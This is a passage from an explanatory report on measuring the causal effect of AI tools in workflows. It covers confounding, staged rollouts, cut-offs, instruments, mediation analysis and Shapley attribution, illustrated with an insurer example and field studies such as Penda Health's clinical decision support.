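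The 1.5-point difference is relevant to deciding whether the AI should settle every claim. The insurer's gain from its present arrangement depends instead on how people would have done on the 1,000 claims that the AI settled. Given the mix of 800 easy claims and 200 hard ones, people would have got 840 right. The AI got 846 right, so it adds six correct claims, or 0.6 percentage points. This is the effect on the treated, meaning the average effect on the cases that went to the AI.

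### Adjusting for recorded features

The simple adjustment above compares claims of the same difficulty, then averages the differences, weighted by the mix of claims the question calls for. With dozens of recorded features, such as the type of policy and the amount claimed, almost no two claims match on everything. Analysts therefore often estimate a propensity score, the probability that a claim with given features goes to the AI, and compare claims with similar scores. A newer method, double machine learning, uses one model to predict from the features whether a claim goes to the AI and another to predict its result. The analyst then checks whether the two models' prediction errors are related.

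All these methods rest on two assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that, among claims with the same recorded features, the route a claim took was unrelated to how well it would have turned out on either route. Overlap means that every kind of claim has some chance of taking either route.

Unconfoundedness fails when the person routing the claims uses information that is missing from the file. Suppose clerks can tell on the phone when a customer disputes the facts, and never send those claims to the AI. Half of the 800 hard claims that people settled were disputed. People got 45% of these right and 75% of the undisputed ones, which averages to the 60% in the table. All 200 of the AI's hard claims were undisputed, so its 55% should be compared with 75%. The AI is therefore 20 points worse than people on those claims, not 5. The 15-point error is the difference between the two groups in their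 share of disputed claims (50 percentage points) multiplied by the difference in people's accuracy between undisputed and disputed claims (30 points). Overlap also fails, because the AI never handled a disputed claim.

The analyst should adjust only for features the insurer recorded before the claim reached the AI. For example, the time a reviewer spends on a file depends partly on whether the AI has already assessed it, so adjusting for that time would remove part of the effect the insurer wants to measure.

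### A rollout in stages

Insurers seldom introduce an AI everywhere on the same day, so offices that don't have it yet can serve as a comparison. Suppose the northern office gets the AI assessor in March and its correct claims rise from 79 to 91 per 100, while the southern office, still without the AI, rises from 75 to 77. The northern office gained 12 and would presumably have gained 2 anyway, so the estimated effect is 10 more correct claims per 100. This method, called difference-in-differences, tolerates permanent differences between the offices because it compares each office with its own past. But it assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the AI both offices would have changed by the same amount.

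Managers can easily break the assumption that the offices would have moved in parallel without the AI. If head office gives the AI first to an office that had a terrible quarter, that office would probably have recovered anyway. If the AI arrives together with a redesigned claim form, the estimate includes the effects of both. Analysts usually check whether the offices moved in parallel before the rollout, which is reassuring but provides little evidence about what happened afterwards.

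Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, used this design to study 5,172 customer-support agents at a large company that sells business software. The AI, built on the now very old GPT-3 model, suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore. Staff got it mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Chats went to whichever agent was free, so agents with the AI were not being sent easier ones. The choice of agents was the greater worry, because managers decided who would get the AI and when.

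The agents who received the tool resolved 2.5 problems an hour afterwards, and those who never received it resolved 1.7. But the first group already resolved 2.0 an hour before the tool arrived. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.47 an hour, or 23.9%, when they controlled only for month and location. The estimate fell to 0.30, or 15.2%, when they also compared each agent with their own earlier performance and controlled for months of experience. Differences in which agents got the tool and how experienced they were had accounted for more than a third of the first estimate. The gain appeared in the first month and persisted, while customer satisfaction hardly changed.

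The timing of the rollout makes parallel trends fairly plausible. Only two people could give the three-hour training, the company had capped its budget, and managers tended to put members of one team into different sessions to avoid disrupting service. The company had also run a small pilot in August 2020, randomly giving the tool to about half of some 50 agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar effect there, but they had no data on the pilot's control group and had to compare the treated agents with all the other untreated agents, so the pilot is weaker support than a randomised test would normally be.

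A staged rollout can also give a wrong estimate when the AI's effect grows with practice. In the earlier example, the AI added 4 correct claims per 100 in the first month, 10 in the second and 16 in the third. Suppose the northern office starts in January and the southern office in March. Between February and March the southern office gains 4, but the northern office gains 6. An analyst who uses the northern office as the comparison will conclude that the AI made the southern office worse by 2. Analysts can avoid this error by comparing new users only with offices that have not started yet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried several estimators designed for this problem and got similar results.

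That remedy stops working once everybody has the AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) ran into this problem at a software company that had set its staff a public target. Developers' output was flat before they adopted AI, as parallel trends would require, but non-users became rare after each new model release. The direction of the effect was clear, but its estimated size ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 depending on the estimator.

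### A confidence cut-off

Some AI systems handle only the cases they are confident about. In a German study of more than 460,000 women, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the software marked examinations as normal or suspicious when its confidence was high and gave no prediction for the rest. Suppose the insurer similarly has the AI settle every claim with a confidence score of 0.80 or more, while people settle the others.

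Overlap is missing almost everywhere, since no claim at 0.95 goes to a person. But near the 0.80 cut-off, a claim that scores 0.81 is hardly different from one that scores 0.79. In a regression discontinuity design, the analyst plots the share of correct claims against the score, fits a line on each side of the cut-off and measures the jump between them. If the lines meet the cut-off at 91% on the human side and 88% on the AI side, the AI is 3 points worse than people on claims near the cut-off, and the insurer should raise the threshold.

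Comparing claims just below and just above the 0.80 threshold assumes that nothing else changes there and that nobody can choose which side a claim falls on. Clerks may learn that leaving a field blank lowers the score and sends the claim to a person. An unusual number of claims just below the threshold would be a warning sign of this. If the insurer also pays claims above 0.80 on the same day, faster payment could account for some of the jump in outcomes. If the vendor updates the model halfway through the quarter, a score of 0.80 may no longer describe the same kind of claim, and the analyst should treat the two halves separately.

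The estimate also applies only to claims near the cut-off, so it doesn't measure the AI's effect on claims at 0.99, where the AI may be far better than people. It also needs a lot of data. By the formula for randomised tests, distinguishing 88% from 91% takes about 1,600 claims on each side, all from near the cut-off.

### Accidents that change the route

Sometimes an accident determines whether a case goes to the AI. Suppose the AI assesses 80% of claims before they reach the reviewer on normal days, but only 30% on days when the system is slow. The insurer settles 88% of claims correctly on normal days and 83% on slow ones. On slow days, the AI's share falls by 50 percentage points and the rate of correct settlement falls by 5, so the effect on a claim that the AI assesses is 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 points. The system's slowness is an instrumental variable, something that changes which claims the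 AI assesses and affects the outcome in no other way.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. If the system slows down because a hailstorm has brought in many claims, the reviewers will be rushed on the same days. If the rush accounts for 2 of the 5 points, the true effect is 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6. Dividing by the change in the AI's share magnifies small violations. If slow days had changed that share by only 10 points, the same 2 points would have added 20 to the estimate. An instrument must also be unrelated to the difficulty of the cases, and hailstorm claims may well be harder than others.

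Even a sound instrument measures the effect only for the claims whose route it changes, which are those that the AI would assess on a normal day but not on a slow one. The estimate therefore excludes claims that staff always send to the AI.

Managers might have given the tool to their best agents first, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the date the first person in an agent's team started using the tool as an instrument for the agent's own start date. The estimated effect rose from 0.30 to 0.55 resolutions an hour, or from 15% to roughly 28%. If managers had favoured strong agents, this correction should have lowered the estimate, so the increase eases that worry. It also means that the size of the effect is less certain than the headline 15% implies.

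An unexpected outage is an imperfect instrument for estimating the AI's effect because it takes the AI away from people who are used to it, which is not the same as never having introduced it. When outages interrupted the AI's suggestions, agents who had been using the tool were still more productive than before they had it, apparently because they had learned from it.

### Checking the methods against experiments

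Researchers cannot use records to confirm the assumptions behind any of these designs. But they can take a randomised experiment, ignore its control group, estimate the effect from the remaining records and compare that estimate with the experiment's result.

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, did this with 663 advertising experiments on Facebook. Each experiment randomly divided the advertiser's audience into a group that could see the advertisement and a group that could not. In the typical experiment, 77% of the first group actually saw it. Gordon and colleagues compared these people with the other 23%, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to. The comparison is biased because people who are online more see more advertisements and buy more things. Facebook also favours people it expects to respond, much as the insurer's staff favour claims that the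 AI will get right.

To correct for this, Gordon and colleagues used more than 5,000 features of each person, including Facebook's own predictions of how likely the person was to respond. The median increases were:

| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity-score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
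| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

With adjustment, both methods came closer to the truth than the raw comparison in about four-fifths of cases. But the double machine learning estimates still differed significantly from the experimental results in about three-quarters of cases. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) recounts an earlier study of 15 experiments, from which Gordon and others concluded that good data were not enough. The later study, with far more features and a more modern method, reached the same conclusion.

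Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Facebook chooses an advertisement by auction each time a space comes up, but it does not keep the information about that moment that the auction used, so the features describe only the person. An insurer is in a better position because it routes thousands of claims instead of billions of advertisements and can store every input to the router. The study also found smaller errors when fewer of the eligible people had seen the advertisement, probably because more people were left for comparison. This suggests that an insurer's records from early in a rollout are more useful than those from the end.

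*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) provides a similar check for an AI tool. It covers experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer gave GitHub Copilot to randomly chosen developers, or to teams in a random order. At the time, in 2022 and 2023, Copilot mainly completed lines of code. Cui and colleagues estimated its effect on weekly pull requests, which are finished pieces of code submitted for review, once using the random assignment as an instrument and once using difference-in-differences based on when each developer began to use the tool.

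| Increase in pull requests | From random assignment | From difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% | 8% |
| Accenture | 18% | 53% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 54% | 2% |
| Combined | 26% | 6% |

The estimates from the records were lower than the experimental estimates at two companies and much higher at the third, so no single correction would have fixed them all. But the experiments were noisy. Their combined estimate of 26% has a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%, and the estimate from the records lies just inside it. The two methods also cover different people. With random assignment as the instrument, the experiments measure the effect on developers who adopted Copilot because of the assignment, while difference-in-differences covers everyone who adopted it. The comparison therefore does not prove that the estimates from the records were wrong.

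Estimates from records where nothing was randomised can be misleadingly precise. Difference-in-differences gave a combined effect of between about 3% and 10%, a much narrower range than the experiments gave. That range accounts for chance but not for error from a bad comparison. An analyst at Accenture who had only the records would have reported an effect of 34% to 71% with some confidence, although the experiment there could not rule out an effect of zero.

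In breast screening, randomised and non-randomised studies have both found that AI support increases cancer detection. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the increase was 29% in MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, and 17% and 18% in two non-randomised studies. These studies used different workflows, so the difference between the figures may be unrelated to randomisation.

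### Checks that can reject an estimate

Analysts usually can't compare an estimate with the truth, so the next best check is to look for signs that it is wrong. Netflix built this check into software it released in June 2026, which Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*. A person writes the analysis plan, one AI agent carries it out with standard statistical tools, and another criticises the result. The analysis starts with the question of what the ideal A/B test would be, even if nobody could run it.

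The software then checks balance and overlap. For balance, each feature's average must differ between the two groups by less than 0.2 standard deviations, after reweighting if necessary. For overlap, each case's estimated probability of treatment must lie between 0.1 and 0.9. If many cases fall outside that range, the agent drops them, and the critic has to state that the estimate covers only the remaining cases. The agent also repeats the analysis with different limits to see whether the estimate changes.

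Netflix wanted to know whether a new type of entertainment made subscribers more likely to stay. A general-purpose language model given only the plan ran an ordinary regression and wrote a polished report. The same model inside Netflix's workflow estimated an effect a quarter as large. The early users were unlike other subscribers, and most people had almost no chance of trying the new product. InfoQ's *Netflix Open-Sources Agentic Workflow for Causal Inference* (2026) adds that the workflow's critic flagged a failed placebo test. A placebo test looks for an effect where none should exist, for instance in results from before the AI arrived.

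Chou and colleagues also tried the software on a job-training experiment in which training had raised earnings by $1,794. They replaced the control group with people from a general survey, who were so different that the raw comparison made training appear to reduce earnings by $15,205. The agent's estimate was typically wrong by 52%, but the critic did not approve it in 19 of 20 runs.

The insurer's records would fail the balance check at first, because hard claims make up 20% of one group and 80% of the other, a difference of 1.5 standard deviations. They would pass after reweighting by difficulty. They would also pass the overlap check, since the AI gets 80% of easy claims and 20% of hard ones. But the result would be wrong if clerks were holding back disputed claims, because these checks cover only recorded features.

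### When the insurer needs a holdout

Records are most trustworthy when the insurer knows exactly how claims reached the AI. A queue that gives each file to whichever assessor is free comes close to a random draw. A written rule is nearly as good if the insurer stores every input to the rule and, within each kind of claim, some go to the AI and some don't. When experienced staff decide claim by claim, the records leave out some of what the staff knew.

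The size of the estimated effect also matters. Suppose the estimated gain after adjustment is 10 points, and the insurer suspects that 20% of the unassessed claims were disputed but only 10% of the assessed ones. If a dispute lowers the chance of a correct settlement by 30 points, this difference in dispute rates would explain 3 of the 10 points, and the insurer should still keep the AI. The same difference would account for all of a 3-point gain over last year's model.

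For a difference that small, or once every claim goes to the AI, the insurer needs a holdout, a random share of cases kept out of the AI step. It also needs one when a large payment depends on the answer, because analysts can defend many different adjustments. Holding out 5% of 10,000 claims would measure a 10-point effect to within about 3.6 points either way, but the insurer would settle around 50 claims incorrectly that it would have settled correctly with the AI's help. Detecting a 3-point gain would take a larger holdout.

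If staff will not accept a holdout, the insurer can randomise who receives an invitation to use the AI, as Microsoft did with Copilot. The weakness is low take-up, which calls for a larger test. Only 8.5% of Microsoft's invited developers signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails brought the figure to 42.5%.

A holdout also makes the rest of the records more useful. The insurer can estimate the AI's effect from claims that staff routed as usual and compare that estimate with the one from the holdout. If the two agree, the insurer has some reason to trust estimates from the records on questions that the holdout is too small to answer, such as how much the AI helps with storm damage in a single region.

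## Effects that pass through the people in the workflow

A holdout measures how much an AI step adds, but it doesn't explain why the step adds that much. When the AI only gives advice, its effect depends largely on the people who receive it, because advice changes the outcome only if somebody acts on it and the action makes a difference.

Suppose the insurer gives its reviewers a separate tool that checks each settlement before they sign it off. The tool raises an alert on 10% of claims, and 90% of the alerts point to a real mistake. Reviewers act on half of these correct alerts, and a fifth of their actions change the result. When an action doesn't change the result, either the reviewer would have caught the mistake anyway or the customer cannot supply the document needed to correct it. Out of 100 claims, the tool raises 9 correct alerts, reviewers act on 4.5 of them, and 0.9 claims end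 up correct that would otherwise have been wrong.

The vendor's alerts are 90% accurate, and making them perfect would raise the gain only from 0.9 to 1.0. If reviewers instead acted on every correct alert, the gain would rise to 1.8, provided that a fifth of the additional actions also mattered. If reviewers also act on half of the false alerts, and a fifth of those actions spoil a correct settlement, the insurer loses 0.1 and the net gain falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

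A long chain also makes the effect on the final outcome hard to detect. Suppose the alerts raise the share of claims that reviewers reopen from 10% to 14.5%. By the formula for randomised tests, detecting that change would take about 830 claims per arm. Detecting a rise in correct settlements from 80% to 80.9% would take about 30,500 per arm. A study of ordinary size will therefore tend to detect an AI's effect on what people did but miss its effect on the result.

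### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians call a variable through which an effect travels a mediator. Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect travels that way. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, define the parts in terms of potential outcomes. Let t be 1 if a claim goes through the workflow with the AI and 0 if it goes through without. Let M(t) be what the reviewer then does, for example whether they ask the customer for more evidence. Let Y(t, m) be the result of the claim when the AI's presence is t and the reviewer's action is m. For one claim:

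Total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

Indirect effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

Direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the AI stays in place and the reviewer switches from what they would have done without it to what they do with it. The direct effect is the change the AI makes while the reviewer does what they would have done without it, for instance because the AI gets the arithmetic right in its proposal. The two add up to the total effect because Y(1, M(0)) cancels. Researchers estimate the average of each over all claims.

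Suppose the insurer randomises the AI assessor, finds the removal effect of 10 again, and also records when reviewers ask for more evidence:

| | No evidence requested | Evidence requested | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 79% correct (80 claims in 100) | 84% correct (20 in 100) | 80% correct |
| With the AI | 87% correct (40 in 100) | 92% correct (60 in 100) | 90% correct |

In both arms, claims with a request come out correct 5 percentage points more often than claims without one, and the AI leads reviewers to make 40 more requests per 100 claims. An analyst who took the table at face value would calculate an indirect effect of 0.40 × 5 = 2 points and a direct effect of 8 points. The insurer would conclude that its reviewers' response hardly matters.

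But reviewers ask for evidence when something about a claim bothers them. Suppose that, if nobody asked, the claims they ask about would be 10 points less likely than other claims to end up correct. A request then actually adds 15 points, so the indirect effect is 6 and the direct effect is 4. The table could instead exaggerate what a request achieves if most requests came from careful reviewers who do everything else better too.

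### Why randomising the AI is not enough

To separate the two effects, an analyst needs an assumption that Imai and colleagues call sequential ignorability. Among claims with the same recorded features, the AI's presence must be unrelated to how the reviewer would act and how the claim would turn out. Among claims in the same arm with the same recorded features, the reviewer's action must also be unrelated to how the claim would turn out, which rules out any unrecorded cause that influences both the action and the outcome.

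Randomising the AI guarantees only the part of the assumption that concerns the AI. Both arms get the same mix of odd claims and careful reviewers, but within each arm the reviewers still choose what to do. Imai and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment in which 136 students watched a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally as either free speech or a threat to public order. The experiment tested whether the report changed the students' tolerance of the Klan by changing how much they cared about public order. The report was randomised, but the students' politics were not, and their politics could influence both their concern for public order and their tolerance of the Klan.

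Recording more features does not always help. Suppose the AI saves reviewers time, and a reviewer with time to spare both asks for more evidence and checks everything else more carefully. The AI then affects spare time, which affects both the decision and the outcome. Imai and colleagues point out that the data then cannot separate the AI's effect through the decision from its effect through other routes without a further assumption, even if the insurer has timed every reviewer.

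According to *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012), no experiment can enforce the part of the assumption that concerns the mediator, even by randomising. The formulas contain Y(1, M(0)), the result for a claim that has the AI but whose reviewer acts as if it did not, and no claim in an ordinary test is handled that way. *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2012) shows that, without the assumption, the limits that the random draw alone places on the indirect effect leave even its sign open. For the insurer's table, the indirect effect could be anything from a loss of 10 correct claims per 100 to a gain of 75.

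### Designs that control the reviewer's action

The insurer can learn more by also controlling the reviewer's action. In a parallel design, it runs two tests at once. One randomises the AI and leaves reviewers free, which gives the total effect of 10 points. The other randomises both the AI and whether the reviewer must ask for evidence. In the example, 77% of claims would be correct with neither the AI nor a request, 81% with only the AI, 92% with only a request and 96% with both. The AI adds 4 points whether or not the reviewer asks. If this is true of each claim and not just on average, the direct effect is 4 points and the remaining 6 pass through the request. The weakness is that a reviewer who asks only because a computer told them to may ask a pointless question.

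In a crossover design, a reviewer handles each claim twice. The first time, the reviewer works without the AI, and the insurer records whether they ask for evidence. The second time, the reviewer has the AI but must make the same choice about evidence. The insurer can then observe Y(1, M(0)) directly, as long as the reviewer's memory of the claim does not affect the second pass. The insurer would have to use old files and wait some months between passes. The design suits software better, since an engineer can rerun an AI agent that keeps no memory of its last run.

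Often nobody can dictate what the person does, as with a doctor and a patient. Imai (2011), in *Causal Mechanisms*, describes an encouragement design for such cases. The researcher randomises the treatment, then randomly encourages the action, discourages it or does neither. The insurer could show some reviewers a reminder to ask for evidence. The reminder serves as an instrumental variable for the request, with the usual limits of an instrument.

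An organisation that can do none of this can still calculate how wrong its assumption would have to be for the indirect effect to disappear. In the insurer's table, the indirect effect is 0.40 × (5 + d), where d is how many points harder the claims with a request were. It is zero only if d is −5, meaning that the claims with a request were 5 points easier. Imai and colleagues consider this sensitivity analysis essential because nobody can test the assumption directly, even in a randomised experiment.

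### A third of an effect, attributed to document length

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at the clothing retailer Gap that is a useful example of mediation analysis and of how much can go wrong with it. The 388 employees worked in pairs. Everyone had Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, and the experiment varied only how they used it. Half of the pairs wrote a one-page plan in whatever way they liked. The rest had to meet by video, talk the plan through and ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript. A language model graded the plans out of 22. The pairs who had to use the video method scored 10.7 on average, against 15.6 for the pairs who chose their own.

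The pairs under the protocol also wrote shorter documents (454 words against 740), and the AI grader tended to score longer documents higher. Farach and colleagues therefore ran a mediation analysis with word count as the mediator. They attributed 1.61 of the 4.96 points, about a third, to the shorter documents and the other 3.34 to everything else.

The split is valid only if nothing unrecorded influenced both the length of a plan and its quality, and that is hard to believe here. Of the 62 protocol pairs that described how they had worked, 23 never managed to meet. A pair that spent much of its 30 minutes trying to connect would probably write a shorter and worse plan. Recording the failed meetings would not have fixed the estimate, because the protocol caused them. The published interval for the effect through length, 0.80 to 2.59 points, accounts only for chance, not for this bias.

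Even if the estimate were correct, that third might be a measurement error. The retailer should subtract it if the grader simply favours long documents, but not if the longer plans contained more useful ideas, because then the loss was real.

The total effect is uncertain too. The protocol pairs all worked in the afternoon and the others in the morning, so fatigue or a slow network could account for some of the gap. Only 71 of the 97 protocol pairs produced a plan, against 93 of the other 97. Farach and colleagues calculated that the protocol would still have lowered scores by at least 3.3 points under the worst assumptions about the missing plans. Since both groups had Copilot, the experiment measures the effect of one way of organising people around an AI, not the value of the AI.

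### Advice to clinicians in Kenya

The fullest evidence on the chain from advice to outcome comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see patients there without a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the officer's notes during the visit and returns a green signal for no concern, a yellow signal with advice the officer can open, or a red pop-up the officer has to acknowledge. The officer makes every decision. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in May 2024 and has since surpassed with newer models.

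*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) analysed 39,849 visits from early 2025, when Penda had randomly given half of its officers access to AI Consult. Independent doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (one fewer in every 18 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other officers' patients. That difference could be due to chance, and fewer than two in five patients answered the calls. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

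The doctors rated written records rather than the consultations themselves. AI Consult prompted officers to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were typically 600 characters long, compared with 490 for officers without it. A longer note can record good care that a short one omits, so part of the fall in errors may reflect better notes rather than better care. When Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models rate the records instead, the fall in treatment errors grew to between 19% and 22%. They suggest this may be because a language model had already assessed the notes during the visit.

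Korom and colleagues could also observe the middle of the chain, because the software ran in the background for officers without the tool and logged the alerts it would have shown. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so officers who could see the alerts were barely acting on them. Penda then made the software faster, had experienced colleagues coach the others, and told each officer how they compared with their peers. The unresolved rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been chance, to 13%. The underlying model stayed the same, but Penda had also refined its instructions to the model in the first month, so coaching accounts for only part of the improvement.

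Some of the gain came before any alert in a visit. The share of visits in which the software's first reading was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool and stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Officers had apparently learned to avoid the mistakes the tool flagged. An analyst who used "acted on the alert" as the mediator would count this improvement as a direct effect of the AI, although it depends entirely on what the officers had learned.

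### A trial with patients' outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Medicine*) reports a trial of whether the tool benefited patients, with 103 officers and 9,691 patients. The tool used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. The researchers randomised officers instead of patients to limit contamination. They phoned patients three and 14 days after the visit, and a panel of six Kenyan family doctors decided whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms or the officer had missed a diagnosis.

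The panel gave higher ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the tool. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI arm (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other arm (2.0%). The estimated odds of failure, meaning the chance that treatment fails divided by the chance that it does not, were slightly higher in the AI arm before adjustment (odds ratio 1.08) but lower after it (0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

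The most likely reason is that the two arms treated patients at the 16 clinics in different proportions, because the random draw did not spread the officers evenly. Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI arm and 401 to the other, while Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, regardless of the officer, the raw comparison partly reflects differences between clinics. An imbalance like this can reverse a result, as it did when the insurer's AI got most of the easy claims. The adjusted analysis allows for differences between clinics and between officers.

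Press accounts of the trial differ in which result they report. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the adjusted result, a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw rates, 2.2% against 2.0%. The adjusted figure is the better guide. Agweyu and colleagues translate it into five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

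### Where the chain broke

Agweyu and colleagues also had the panel review 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. The panel considered 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the officer's choice justified in only 284 cases. At least 521 of the 716 unjustified choices involved a full or partial departure from the advice, because officers followed it fully in only 195 cases.

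The officers' response therefore limited the tool's effect more than the accuracy of its advice did. A newer model could raise the share of appropriate red alerts only from 92% to 100%, though it might also spot problems that GPT-4o missed or explain them more persuasively. Some of the refusals may also have been sounder than they looked. In the survey by Korom and colleagues, one officer complained that the tool objected to injections even for patients whose notes said they were vomiting everything, and another asked that it consider which drugs were available locally. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public that the advice was helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

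Even when an officer follows the advice, the patient's outcome may not change. Many illnesses in primary care clear up on their own, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham statement. Treatment failed for only about 2% of patients, so no tool could have prevented more than about two failures per 100 patients. Agweyu and colleagues had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Co-author Bilal Mateen told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

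Patient-reported outcomes can make better treatment look worse. In the data of Korom and colleagues, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines went on to seek care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. This is presumably because some patients wanted a medicine they did not need. An AI that leads officers to write fewer needless prescriptions could therefore cause more patients to seek care elsewhere.

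Advice can prevent more harm when patients are sicker. In *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving*, the cardiologist Topol describes a trial of nearly 16,000 patients at two Taiwanese hospitals that randomised whether doctors received an AI alert about the patient's electrocardiogram. Deaths within 90 days were 17% lower with the alerts.

### What the person already knows

An action that follows AI advice changes the result only if the person would have done something else without it, which depends on what they already knew. Amin and colleagues express this as an equation, which they prove for several common measures of error, including squared error:

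Gain from the advice = value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge − cost of using the advice badly

Both terms measure changes in the average loss from errors. The value of the AI's information is never negative, because someone who used information perfectly could ignore anything useless. Advice therefore makes decisions worse only when the loss from misuse exceeds the value of the new information.

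An example by Amin and colleagues shows how large that value can be. In it, neither the doctor nor the AI alone can justify treatment. The disease affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't, and their mistakes are independent. In a population of a million, the AI flags 700 ill people and 9,990 healthy ones, so a person it flags has a 6.5% chance of being ill. The doctor and the AI both flag 490 ill people and about 100 healthy ones, so a person flagged by both has an 83.1% chance of being ill.

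The calculation fails if the reviewing doctor and the AI rely on the same evidence. Amin and colleagues define overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If the insurer's AI uses ten equally informative facts about a claim and the doctor already knows six of them, the overlap is 0.6. A doctor who treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation counts those six facts twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

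The table below applies their formulas to a reviewer estimating the right settlement, with an overlap of 0.6. The figures are average squared errors. Someone who knows nothing about the particular claim has an error of 1, and the reviewer working alone has an error of 0.5.

| Strength of the AI's information (reviewer's = 1) | AI alone | Reviewer with AI, used perfectly | Reviewer with AI, double counting |
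|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.769 | 0.487 | 0.503 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.467 |
| 1.6 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.426 |

Information from the weakest AI improves the reviewer's performance by 0.013, but double counting reduces it by 0.016, so the reviewer does slightly worse with the AI than without it. When the AI is as strong as the reviewer, the two together do better than either alone, even with double counting. With the strongest AI, the insurer would do better without a reviewer who double counts. Even a reviewer who combined the information perfectly would add almost nothing, because that AI already has nearly all of the reviewer's information.

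Amin and colleagues prove that when overlap is below one-half, advice always helps a person who double counts. Above one-half, it helps only if the AI is strong enough, and the required strength rises with the overlap. In the insurer's example, the threshold is 0.4. They also prove that if people never learn to stop double counting, a sufficiently strong AI will eventually do better alone than with them. They suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss instead of what they already know.

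At Penda, officers seem to have made the opposite mistake of leaving good advice unused. The equation covers this too, because its misuse term includes any departure from the best use of the advice. It may also help explain why the trial found so little benefit. By 2020, Penda's on-screen reminders and other quality programmes had raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90%, according to Korom and colleagues, so officers already knew much of what they could learn from the AI.

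The equation assumes that a person working alone makes the best use of what they know, so it leaves out the benefit of being reminded. Njeri told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, who she thought had a cold. AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart problem. The heart rate was already in his record, and Njeri knew what it could mean, but her team may see five or six patients an hour.

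## Dividing the joint outcome with the Shapley value

The removal effects leave 15 of the 50 extra claims unassigned to any of the insurer's three stages, and knowing how much of the AI's effect passes through the reviewer does not assign them. The Shapley value divides all 50 by averaging each stage's contribution over every possible order of adding the stages. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of players who cooperate, and people now also use it to divide costs, profits and the credit for a machine-learning model's predictions.

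### Six orders

Three stages can join in six orders. In each order, a stage gets credit for the change in the joint outcome when it joins.

| Order of joining | Clerk | AI | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk, AI, reviewer | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Clerk, reviewer, AI | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| AI, clerk, reviewer | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| AI, reviewer, clerk | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Reviewer, clerk, AI | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Reviewer, AI, clerk | 15 | 10 | 25 |
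| **Average** | **14.2** | **16.7** | **19.2** |

Every row adds up to 50, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. The orders are used only to calculate these averages. In the work itself, the clerk always goes first and the reviewer last, whichever stages are present. In the third row, for example, the AI starts by assessing raw forms alone, and the clerk is then added at the step before it.

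With more stages, it is easier to group the orders. Let N be the set of all n stages, let S be a coalition, meaning any subset of them, and let v(S) be the joint outcome when only the stages in S are working. The Shapley value of stage i is

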